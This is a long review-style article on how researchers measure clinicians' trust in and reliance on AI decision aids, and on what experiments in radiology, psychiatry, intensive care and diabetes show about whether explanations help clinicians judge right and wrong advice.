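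Healthcare researchers measure trust more often than reliance. Of the 82 user studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, about 30 measured trust, 20 of them with fixed-answer questions. Only two measured reliance, partly because the review defines reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine and counts changes of decision separately, as "explanation power". Six studies measured how far people's judgements moved after they saw an explanation. Most studies used their own questionnaires and almost none reused earlier questions, so scores can't be compared between them. Among the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer.

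### Switching and weight of advice

Measuring behaviour requires two judgements from the same person, one before seeing the model's advice and one after. For a yes-or-no decision, researchers can count *switches*, cases in which someone first disagreed with the advice and then adopted it. For example, a psychiatrist has switched if they planned to discharge a patient but referred him after seeing a high risk score.

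*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's first judgement already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on it. Counting how often final decisions agree with the model therefore exaggerates its influence. The direction of a change matters too. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, physicians changed a drug or fluid dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Those changes may have been towards the suggestion or away from it, and some physicians might have changed the dose on a second look without any advice.

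For numerical estimates, the standard measure is *weight of advice*, which is the change in the person's estimate divided by the distance to the advice:

WoA = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Imagine a clinician who judges from an ultrasound image that a foetus is 180 days old. The model's estimate is 200 days.

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | What the clinician did |
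|---|---|---|
| 175 days | −0.25 | Moved away from the advice |
| 180 days | 0 | Ignored it |
| 190 days | 0.5 | Met it halfway |
| 200 days | 1 | Adopted it |
| 205 days | 1.25 | Went past it |

When the clinician's first estimate is close to the model's, a small change can produce an extreme weight of advice. If the clinician had first said 199 days and then changed to 197, her weight of advice would be −2, the most extreme value so far, even though she moved by only two days. Researchers usually leave such cases out. Averages can also hide differences in how clinicians used the advice. A mean of 0.5 could come from clinicians who always moved halfway to the model's estimate, or from clinicians who copied it for half the patients and ignored it for the rest.

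Neither switching nor weight of advice measures whether people were right to change their answers. A clinician who fully adopts the model's estimate every time has a weight of advice of 1, even if every estimate is wrong.

### Following right and wrong advice

Suppose the adolescent clinic's model recommends for or against referral for 100 patients, and 80 of its recommendations are right. Clinicians accept 70% of the recommendations without explanations and 85% with them, and in both cases they accept right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. Because there are only two options, a clinician who rejects a recommendation makes the right decision if the recommendation was wrong and the wrong decision if it was right. The last column is for a different explanation that does help clinicians spot wrong advice.

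| | No explanation | Explanation that raises all acceptance | Explanation that helps clinicians judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 80 | 56 (70%) | 68 (85%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | 14 (70%) | 17 (85%) | 11 (55%) |
| Right final decisions, of 100 | 62 | 71 | 77 |

With the first explanation, clinicians make nine more right decisions but are no better at telling right advice from wrong. They accept more of everything, and most of what the model recommends is right. Three more patients get the wrong decision because their clinician accepted wrong advice. If a is the share of advice that clinicians accept and p is the share that is right, then

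accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

If only 40 of the 100 recommendations had been right, the same rise in acceptance would have lowered the number of right decisions from 46 to 43. This kind of improvement depends entirely on the model's quality, so it could disappear when the clinic starts to see a different type of patient.

Clinicians who accepted every recommendation without reading it would make 80 right decisions, more than in any column of the table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns against treating higher accuracy as proof of appropriate reliance, since people may merely be complying with an accurate system. Acceptance rates don't prove appropriate reliance either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers a system that is right two-thirds of the time and whose users follow it two-thirds of the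 time. Their decisions could be right anywhere from a third of the time, if they override the system only when it is right, to all of the time, if they override it only when it is wrong.

A common score for appropriate reliance counts how often people accept right advice or reject wrong advice. In the clinic it gives 62 and 71, the same as accuracy, so it also goes up when clinicians merely become more compliant. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) had a very similar result. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the increase in how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper says its result is not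 evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* avoids the problem by using two separate scores. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the advice when they were initially wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their own answer when they were initially right and the advice was wrong. An explanation that only makes people more compliant will raise the first score and lower the second.

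*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern for explanations that included examples. Relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher than with explanations based on features alone, while relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than with no explanation. The ranges are wide and the baselines differ, but a single combined score could have hidden the drop in self-reliance.

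### Ten clinicians and 65 ultrasound images

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured trust and reliance in the same clinicians and separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of foetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They first saw only the image, then the image with the model's estimate, and finally the image with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least 24 hours between stages. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a similar step-by-step design, because explanations may make people more confident in a prediction without improving their decisions.

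The model was an adapted ProtoPNet. Its explanations showed heatmaps and matching regions from its training images, which the instructions summed up as "this looks like that". Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, so nobody in the study had been trained to judge age by eye.

Nicolson and colleagues needed a definition of appropriate reliance for estimates that are never exactly right. They compared the model with the clinician's own first attempt. If p₁ and p₂ are the clinician's first and later estimates, m is the model's and y is the true age, then

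the clinician relied on the model if |p₂ − m| < |p₁ − m|

the model was better if |m − y| < |p₁ − y|

Reliance is appropriate if both statements are true or neither is. Relying on a model that was not better is over-reliance, and failing to rely on a better one is under-reliance. The results were:

| | Image only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
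| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimates (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The predictions clearly helped. Of the changes between the last two columns, only the rise in confidence was statistically significant. Clinicians became surer of their estimates without becoming measurably more accurate or better at knowing when to follow the model. Their answers to the trust questions showed slightly less trust after they saw explanations, though that shift could also be due to chance.

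The model's mean error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied it. When they had explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. This makes 69.2% hard to judge by itself. A clinician who moved towards the model on every image would score the percentage of images on which the model was more accurate, which may well have been higher than 69%.

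The definition is also crude for individual estimates. Suppose a foetus is 200 days old, and a clinician first estimates 190 days while the model estimates 215. If she moves to 200, she is exactly right, but this counts as over-reliance because the model's error was larger than her initial error. If she first estimates 180 and the model estimates 200, moving to 181 counts as appropriate reliance even though she has barely used the advice. Nicolson and colleagues state that they are judging whether the behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved. Weight of advice and mean error capture what the definition misses, so it makes sense to report all three.

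### What ten people can and cannot show

The averages conceal large differences between clinicians. With explanations, errors fell for six clinicians, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's rate of agreement with the predictions rose from 49% to 98%. Another's fell from 97% to 69%, and this clinician made larger errors and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The clinician whose error rose most had found it interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, but a study of ten people could have detected only a very strong pattern.

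The small sample also means that the non-significant result does not show that explanations had no effect. The paper lists each clinician's change in error between the second and third stages. A 95% confidence interval calculated from those ten numbers runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days, so explanations might have been quite useful, useless or slightly harmful.

Every clinician completed the stages in the same order, so explanations always came with the third attempt. Practice could have reduced errors and familiarity could have raised confidence, a possibility that Nicolson and colleagues raise for the clinicians who did not find the explanations helpful. Boredom could have had the opposite effect. A later study could separate these effects from that of the explanations by giving half of the clinicians a third round with predictions alone. It would also need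 to run longer, because clinicians who use a tool for months may learn when to ignore it.

### When clinicians say that explanations raised their trust

Brown and colleagues found a more favourable result when they asked 39 nurses and physicians to rate three kinds of explanation for a hospital alarm. Participants rated whether each explanation had increased their trust in the model's predictions, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The average was 0.54 for feature attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules, all between "neutral" and "agree somewhat".

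The wording of the questions probably explains part of the contrast with the ultrasound study. Nicolson and colleagues asked about trust twice and compared the answers. Brown and colleagues asked people to report a change in their trust and credit it to something they had just seen, which makes it easy to say yes out of politeness. Of the 62 people who started the survey, 39 finished it, and those who disliked the explanations may have been more likely to leave.

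The cases limit the result further. There were only five, and a clinician on the research team had confirmed that all of them looked high-risk. No participant saw a false alarm, so higher trust was never a mistake. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may not match objective measures.

Brown and colleagues did include one measure of behaviour. Participants ranked the five readings they thought most indicated danger, then could change the ranking after each explanation. They made 0.81 changes on average after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. Brown and colleagues conclude that attributions are the most influential and recommend that hospitals prioritise them. But an attribution chart is a list of about five readings with a number for each, so it is the easiest of the three to copy into a ranking of five. The task also shows only that participants'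 rankings moved towards the readings the model relied on, because none of them had to decide what to do for a patient.

### Five psychologists and a screening model

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish clinic that offers cognitive behavioural therapy online. The model uses patients' questionnaire answers and background details to predict which of four treatments (for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia) suits them. It combines the answers into a score for each questionnaire. Its screen shows how likely each treatment is to suit the patient, how uncertain that estimate is, and which scores count for and against the treatment. Five of the nine members of the clinic's screening team tried the model on four invented patients while thinking aloud.

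The psychologists came to trust the model largely because its predictions matched their own. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that they and the model might both be wrong. Another disagreed with a prediction about phobias but said this did not reduce their trust. If agreement raises trust and disagreement doesn't lower it, trust can only grow, however good or bad the model is.

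Agreement was also to be expected because the developers had trained the model on 1,068 of the clinic's patients, using the treatment that its psychologists had chosen as the correct answer. The model had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on patients held back for testing, but the interviewers did not show the psychologists any figures on its validity. Several said they would want such evidence before using it. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias.

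The interviews also showed a benefit that a trust score would not have measured. One of the invented patients had low scores on every questionnaire, which puzzled several psychologists. The model predicted treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation highlighted his "yes" to a question about phobias, which some of them had overlooked. They could check that answer in the record at once, so they had a good reason to change their minds whether or not they trusted the model.

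The psychologists also set sensible limits. They would let the model send clear cases on to an interview but not reject anyone, and they wanted it to take account of suicide risk and of what patients had written in their own words. But these five people, most of whom already used AI in their private lives, were describing what they expected to do, which may differ from what they would do on a busy morning with 30 applications to screen.

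### Rated usefulness and actual prescribing

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested whether doctors' opinions of explanations matched how much the explanations influenced their prescribing. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. For some patients, the doctors saw only the patient's record. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation.

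Each doctor saw a given patient only once, so Nagendran and colleagues compared doctors with one another instead of comparing first and second judgements. Doctors who saw the AI's recommendation chose fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who had only the record. With an explanation added, the average difference was 85 ml an hour, so the explanation had no detectable extra influence. The researchers ignored whether doses were higher or lower when they averaged the differences, so both figures include some of the ordinary variation between doctors.

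Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average. Their ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations for clinicians.

In the ultrasound study, by contrast, clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve (r = −0.74 between their ratings and the change in error). The two results are compatible, because the ultrasound study measured accuracy and the other measured how closely doctors followed the advice. The ultrasound result comes from ten people and is one of many associations the researchers tested, so it is weak support for going back to questionnaires.

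The sepsis explanation was poor, which limits how far the result applies. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The explanation listed the five readings on which the patient was most typical of the group, so it gave reasons for the grouping but not for the dose. Some doctors said the listed readings made no physiological sense.

### Psychiatry's missing right answer

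Nagendran and colleagues could measure influence but not appropriate reliance, because nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis. Most psychiatric decisions also lack a known best answer. If researchers scored the Danish psychologists against their colleagues' treatment choices, a psychologist who followed the model would get credit for reproducing the clinic's habits, good or bad.

Researchers could have several experienced clinicians interview each patient at length, without seeing the model's output, and use their joint diagnosis as the standard. The score would then show how well people rely on the model as judged against careful colleagues, which is useful if the researchers report it that way. Researchers can also write cases with clear answers and control when the model's advice is wrong.

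The clinician's decision changes what happens to the patient, so real patients' outcomes are a less objective measure of appropriate reliance than they seem. Suppose the model gives a teenager a high risk of self-harm, his psychiatrist admits him, and he comes to no harm. His record would look the same whether the model was wrong and the psychiatrist over-relied on it, or the model was right and the admission protected him.

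## What experiments with clinicians have found

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. The clinicians saw some cases without help, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and an explanation. Because psychiatry has no established right answer for such choices, five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated every option in advance.

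### Choosing an antidepressant

Each written case gave the patient's age and job, the length of the illness, an antidepressant that had already failed, and two possible reasons to avoid certain drugs, only one of which was relevant. The specialists scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0). Jacobs and colleagues gave each drug the most common of its five scores, and measured a clinician's accuracy as the average score of the drugs that clinician chose.

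Clinicians worked through 17 cases in random order, 12 of them with a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without running an AI, and made eight right and four wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines prefer other drugs for such patients. The screen always listed five drugs with the recommended one at the top. For wrong recommendations, the researchers changed only the top drug, so four reasonable choices remained.

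A recommendation could come with no explanation or with one of three kinds. A placebo said only that it came from the patient's diagnostic codes. A feature-based explanation named four items in the patient's history that had contributed to it. A heuristic explanation gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Without a recommendation, clinicians scored 0.357 on average. With one, they scored:

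| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All cases | 0.384 | 0.299 |

The simulated AI would have scored 0.667 by itself. Clinicians who saw its recommendations scored 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without them. Wrong recommendations lowered their score by 0.058, which was statistically significant, while right ones raised it by 0.027, which could be chance. Because there were two right recommendations for each wrong one, these effects nearly cancelled out. If both figures are accurate, a model would have to be right more than about 68% of the time for clinicians to do better with it than without it.

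Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse. They emphasise that clinicians scored 0.262 when wrong recommendations came with feature-based explanations, significantly lower than the 0.357 they scored without any recommendation. But that difference includes the harm from the wrong recommendation as well as any harm from the explanation. Clinicians given wrong recommendations without an explanation scored 0.298, so adding the explanation lowered the score by only 0.036, with a rough 95% interval from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.03. Feature-based explanations clearly failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but it is unclear from this experiment whether they did any harm.

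The clinicians did not notice how well or badly they were doing. Their confidence was 3.67 out of 5 without a recommendation and 3.62 with a wrong one. They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52). The type of explanation made no measurable difference to these ratings.

One result raises doubts about the data. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were extremely familiar. Picking at random from the 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, so the second group may have been guessing, although experience may instead have made them sceptical. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning also tended to choose worse drugs, feel more confident and rate the recommendations as more helpful. The researchers recruited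 participants through social media over two days in August 2019 and gave each a $20 gift card, so some may have clicked through without reading the cases. Careless answers would make every effect in the table look smaller than it is.

The setting was also artificial in a way that matters for reliance, because the researchers told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model to keep them from learning how accurate the AI was and where it tended to go wrong. The specialists all worked in the north-eastern United States, so some of the low scores may reflect differences in prescribing habits.

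### A biased model with and without explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The study ran from April 2022 to January 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The Hospitalist reports that each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Six of the cases came with AI predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

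Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. A systematically biased model makes the same mistake about the same kind of patient, such as reporting pneumonia in everyone over 80. Explanations should help here, because a clinician who sees that the model is responding to the wrong thing can ignore its prediction.

Clinicians had an accuracy of 73.0% without AI, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, a 2026 paper that cites the experiment. The predictions changed that figure by these percentage points:

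| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The 9.1-point fall came from the biased predictions rather than the explanations, since clinicians who saw the biased predictions without explanations did even worse. Jabbour and colleagues estimated the benefit of explaining the biased model at 2.3 points (the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding), which was not statistically significant. Even if that benefit is real, it recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions.

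Explanations added 1.5 points to the standard model's benefit, so both estimates slightly favour explanations. Jabbour and colleagues therefore found no evidence that explanations make over-reliance worse, but their result counts against using explanations as a safeguard. It fits Ghassemi's objection to heatmaps, since a clinician who sees a highlighted patch of lung can easily think of a plausible reason for the highlighting.

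### What the explanation adds to the prediction

Experiments need three conditions to separate the effect of an explanation from that of a prediction: no AI, the prediction alone, and the prediction with its explanation. The ultrasound study of ten clinicians used this design and found that the predictions did most of the good. Two others had similar results:

| | No AI | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
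|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans: correct diagnoses by 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Insulin: average dosing error of 8 clinicians | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Insulin: confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies published up to November 2025, including the neurosurgeon study. Each surgeon in that study read 25 MRI scans under all three conditions, and the explanations were SmoothGrad saliency maps. The prediction raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. The map added another 0.8 points, or about seven more correct readings out of 875, which could be chance. When surgeons changed a decision because of the map, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

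He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, ran the insulin experiment with the records of 40 hospital patients. They measured error as the difference from the dose three specialists had agreed on. Clinicians made significantly smaller errors with an explained recommendation than with no AI. But the improvement over the recommendation alone was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the explanation helped. Clinicians' confidence rose at each step, as it did in the ultrasound study.

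News reports often attribute the effects of an AI's prediction to its explanation. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, describes a randomised trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on head scans. The trial ran from February to August 2023. Each participant read 50 scans with no AI, with a prediction alone, or with a prediction and an annotated scan. The AI was right on 80% of the scans.

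The main result is an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis with annotated AI predictions compared with no AI, which would take a reader who is right on 80% of scans to about 88%. The prediction itself, rather than the annotation, may account for most of this improvement, and the figure covers only scans on which the AI was right. Yesil also reports that participants rated annotated predictions slightly more useful than plain ones, but this comparison measures their opinions and not their diagnostic accuracy.

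Yesil also reports that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same paper, takes its title from this result. The result depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. With 50 scans and an AI that is right on 80%, a clinician has 40 chances to reject right advice and only 10 to accept wrong advice. Someone who rejected 15% of the right advice and accepted 50% of the wrong advice would make six errors by rejecting and five by accepting, despite being much worse at spotting the AI's mistakes than at recognizing its right answers. Rejecting right advice was also associated with high uncertainty, so some of those scans were probably hard to read with or without AI.

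Evidence on whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice is mostly discouraging. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numbers made them less likely to follow the AI's mistakes. The researchers had drawn these explanations by hand, so a poor explanation method can't be the whole reason for the failure. In another study, eye-tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to a saliency explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

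### A wrong reason for a good dose

He and colleagues also tested wrong explanations while keeping the advice the same. For 10 patients, they shuffled the explanation so that it matched inputs with contributions that belonged to other inputs. Specialists checked that none of the results made clinical sense. The clinicians saw the AI's usual dose with the shuffled explanation and did not know anything was wrong with it.

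AI assistance helped less and in some cases did harm, especially for junior clinicians. They had the same recommended dose as before, so the explanation must have influenced them. A clinician who sees a nonsensical reason may reject a sound dose, which would be under-reliance caused by the explanation. But He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so part of the harm may have been that clinicians lost confidence in doses that were still right. The study included only eight clinicians and 10 patients, so it should be repeated on a larger scale.

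The same paper raises a problem with the explanations it treats as correct. He and colleagues started with a version of Shapley values that gives separate credit to pairs of inputs. They then had three specialists review the explanations and turned the specialists' objections into constraints. The software looks for the explanation α that minimises

mismatch with the model + Σ λₖ × Constraintₖ(α)

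Each λ sets how heavily the software penalises an explanation for breaking one medical rule. These constraints change the explanation but not the model. For one patient, staff had cut the lunchtime insulin from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next recommended dose. Because that contradicts medical knowledge, the constraints changed the explanation to show the combination raising the dose.

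If the model really did treat the combination backwards, the corrected explanation hid a fault that the original had exposed. Specialists judged 74.3% of explanation items fully correct after the changes, up from 52.5%, which is a gain in plausibility. But an explanation that always agrees with the textbook adds nothing to it. He and colleagues would have done better to use the specialists' objections to look for faults in the dosing model.

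### Who benefits

In the insulin experiment, explained recommendations significantly improved the accuracy of clinicians with one to three years' experience but had little effect on the accuracy of the "senior" group. That group had only four to six years' experience, so the experiment doesn't show how explanations affect consultants. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that Gaube and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with chest X-rays. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine read them significantly better with annotated AI advice, while radiologists improved only slightly.

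Part of the reason is that people who make more mistakes have more to gain from advice that is usually right. Less experienced clinicians don't necessarily use advice more wisely. The benefit that Gaube and colleagues describe in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing x-rays* depends on the advice being correct. The junior clinicians who gained most from good insulin explanations were also harmed most by scrambled ones. In the skin disease experiments, medical students seemed somewhat less protected than physicians from the classifier's errors.

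In the 2026 reader study *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT*, readers found 89.7% of critical abnormalities on head scans with AI, up from 82.8% without it. Emergency clinicians with AI found about as many as radiologists without it. But the proportion of normal scans that readers correctly cleared fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had a critical abnormality, readers with AI would find about seven more of them and raise about 50 more false alarms. That trade-off may be worthwhile for brain bleeds, but it is harder to justify when a false alarm could put a lasting psychiatric label in a teenager's record. The study compared AI with no AI, so these changes can't be attributed to explanations.

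For psychiatry, this suggests that any benefit would be largest for general practitioners, school counsellors and trainees, who are also less likely to notice when the model has missed a history of mania. A trial that includes only specialists would underestimate both the benefit and the danger. Jacobs and colleagues recruited mostly people working in psychiatry, and the 18 participants in primary care were too few to compare with them.

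### The form and timing of the explanation

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists read X-rays with one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation pointed to features of the patient's own image, and a global one compared the image with a prototype. Radiologists who saw local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice, mostly without noticing the influence. This favours local explanations over global ones, but a comparison between two explanations can't show that either is better than a prediction alone. Greater receptiveness also helps only when the advice is good.

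More detailed explanations can be less useful to clinicians. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis that Ud Din and colleagues rate highly, 28 clinicians saw versions of an AI with progressively more detail, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour and then a refined map with confidence figures. They understood the detailed versions less well than the simplest one and made less accurate diagnoses with them, but their trust did not change.

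The timing of AI help may matter as much as its content. *Assessing the Real-World Utility* reports a 2025 experiment in which eight professionals marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They saw the AI's marks either from the start or only afterwards, as a check on their own work. When they used the AI as a check, their marks matched the standard about 30% better with the explained version than with the opaque one. The explained version took longer to use. Most preferred help from the start, which was also faster, and seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none.

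The 30% is one of the strongest results in favour of explanations, but the explained version also showed the AI's confidence and the threshold it used to decide whether to mark an event. A professional who sees that a mark only just passed the threshold knows to look again, whether or not the rest of the explanation makes sense. People were also scored against the same standard the developers had used to train the AI, so those who followed the AI were likely to score well. Even so, the advantage of judging first fits the skin disease experiments, in which some physicians did worse when they saw a written reason before making their own diagnosis.

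Some researchers design interfaces that make users think before following the AI. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people often accepted an AI's wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to stop and consider. Ud Din and colleagues describe two medical versions of this idea. Showing 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heatmap raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Presenting 10 clinicians with evidence for and against a diagnosis improved both their accuracy and the match between trust and performance. The second design resembles the comparison of candidate disorders that Joyce and colleagues recommend for psychiatry. Both studies are too small to be conclusive.

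### Tests in which the advice is always right

An experiment cannot detect over-reliance if the AI never makes a mistake. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 American clinicians to decide from a photograph and a short description whether a patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection. Clinicians first judged four patients using the Centor score, a standard rule that adds up symptoms. They then judged four others with an AI's answer and one of three kinds of supporting information: figures on the AI's performance, a chart of feature contributions, or similar and contrasting cases. Half the patients in each set had strep.

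The researchers wrote the AI's answers and made all of them correct, which the clinicians did not know.

| Support | Strep cases recognised | Other cases recognised | Agreement with the advice | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 42% | 4.95 |
| AI with performance figures | 62% | 77% | 69% | 4.65 |
| AI with feature contributions | 60% | 65% | 63% | 4.62 |
| AI with examples | 62% | 90% | 76% | 4.82 |

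Gomez and colleagues report both higher accuracy and higher agreement with the AI, but here these are the same result, because when all the advice on a yes-or-no question is right, accuracy is the share of advice that people accept. In every row of the table, the agreement figure equals the average of the first two columns, apart from rounding.

Because the AI's advice was always correct, a clinician who copied it without looking at the photographs would have had the same perfect score as one who examined every photograph and agreed for good reasons. The researchers would have had to include some incorrect advice to tell the two apart. If the AI were wrong about 10 patients in 100, the clinician who copied it would be right about 90, while the careful clinician could be right about all of them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that they used only correct advice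 to keep the study short.

The Centor score was also a weak comparison. It put the chance of strep at 11% to 17% for patients who had it and 5% to 10% for those who did not. A clinician who took those figures literally would conclude that nobody had strep, and the clinicians who saw the score came close to doing so. The AI answered "positive" or "negative", so some of its advantage probably came from giving an answer at all. No group saw the AI's answer by itself, so the experiment can't show that any of the supporting information helped, but it can compare the three kinds. Examples led clinicians to recognise more of the patients without strep than feature contributions did.

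The clinicians followed the AI more than the Centor score but trusted it less, significantly so with performance figures and feature contributions. With the AI, they sent 40% to 51% of the patients without strep for a laboratory test, compared with 30% with the Centor score. The extra tests were a waste in this experiment, but they would have been a sensible precaution if the AI had sometimes made mistakes.

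### Two reviews of the evidence

*Assessing the Real-World Utility* summarises Rosenbacke and colleagues' 2024 systematic review of how explanations affect clinicians' trust. They found that clear and clinically relevant explanations often raised trust, while ambiguous or overly technical ones could lower it. This is useful for designing a screen that clinicians will accept, but it doesn't show whether explanations improve care.

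Ud Din and colleagues cover more outcomes, though only for medical images. The 51 studies involved 861 participants, with a median of 10 per study. They classified the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 0 |
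| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The remaining studies found mixed results or no effect. The results in the table look encouraging except in the last row, which is the only one about whether clinicians resist the AI's mistakes. In one of the two negative studies, 10 clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

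The 23 positive results for accuracy are also less impressive than they seem, because a study could count as positive if clinicians with an explained AI did better than clinicians with no AI. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example, but note elsewhere that the saliency map didn't significantly improve on the prediction alone. Any other studies in this group that didn't test the prediction alone have the same problem, so the count can't show how often explanations improve decisions.

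Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight studies to have a low risk of bias. They automatically classed studies with fewer than 10 clinicians as high-risk, which is a crude but reasonable rule. The eight include the neurosurgeon study, the breast cancer study in which more detail made diagnosis worse, and an emergency department study in which explained predictions changed nothing. Those with more favourable results relied mostly on ratings. In another of the eight, 27 ophthalmologists often understood the AI's output less well than they thought, which is a good reason to discount ratings of understanding.

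One review concludes that explanations based on examples or clinical concepts are more promising than heatmaps. This is plausible, since comparing cases makes a clinician think about alternatives. However, the review's strongest evidence for examples is an experiment with 118 non-experts, and the clearest benefits were in trust and satisfaction. The review also notes that the studies were too different to compare the methods statistically. Hospitals should treat the conclusion as a reason to run head-to-head trials that include predictions without explanations.

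### From test cases to patients

Nearly all of these experiments used written cases, stored scans or old records. Only four of the 51 imaging studies took place in clinical settings with real patients. In one of the four, the emergency department study, 45 physicians saw an AI's reading of chest X-rays with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine COVID-19 work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another reported a significant improvement in diagnosis across three centres, so the emergency department result may not be typical.

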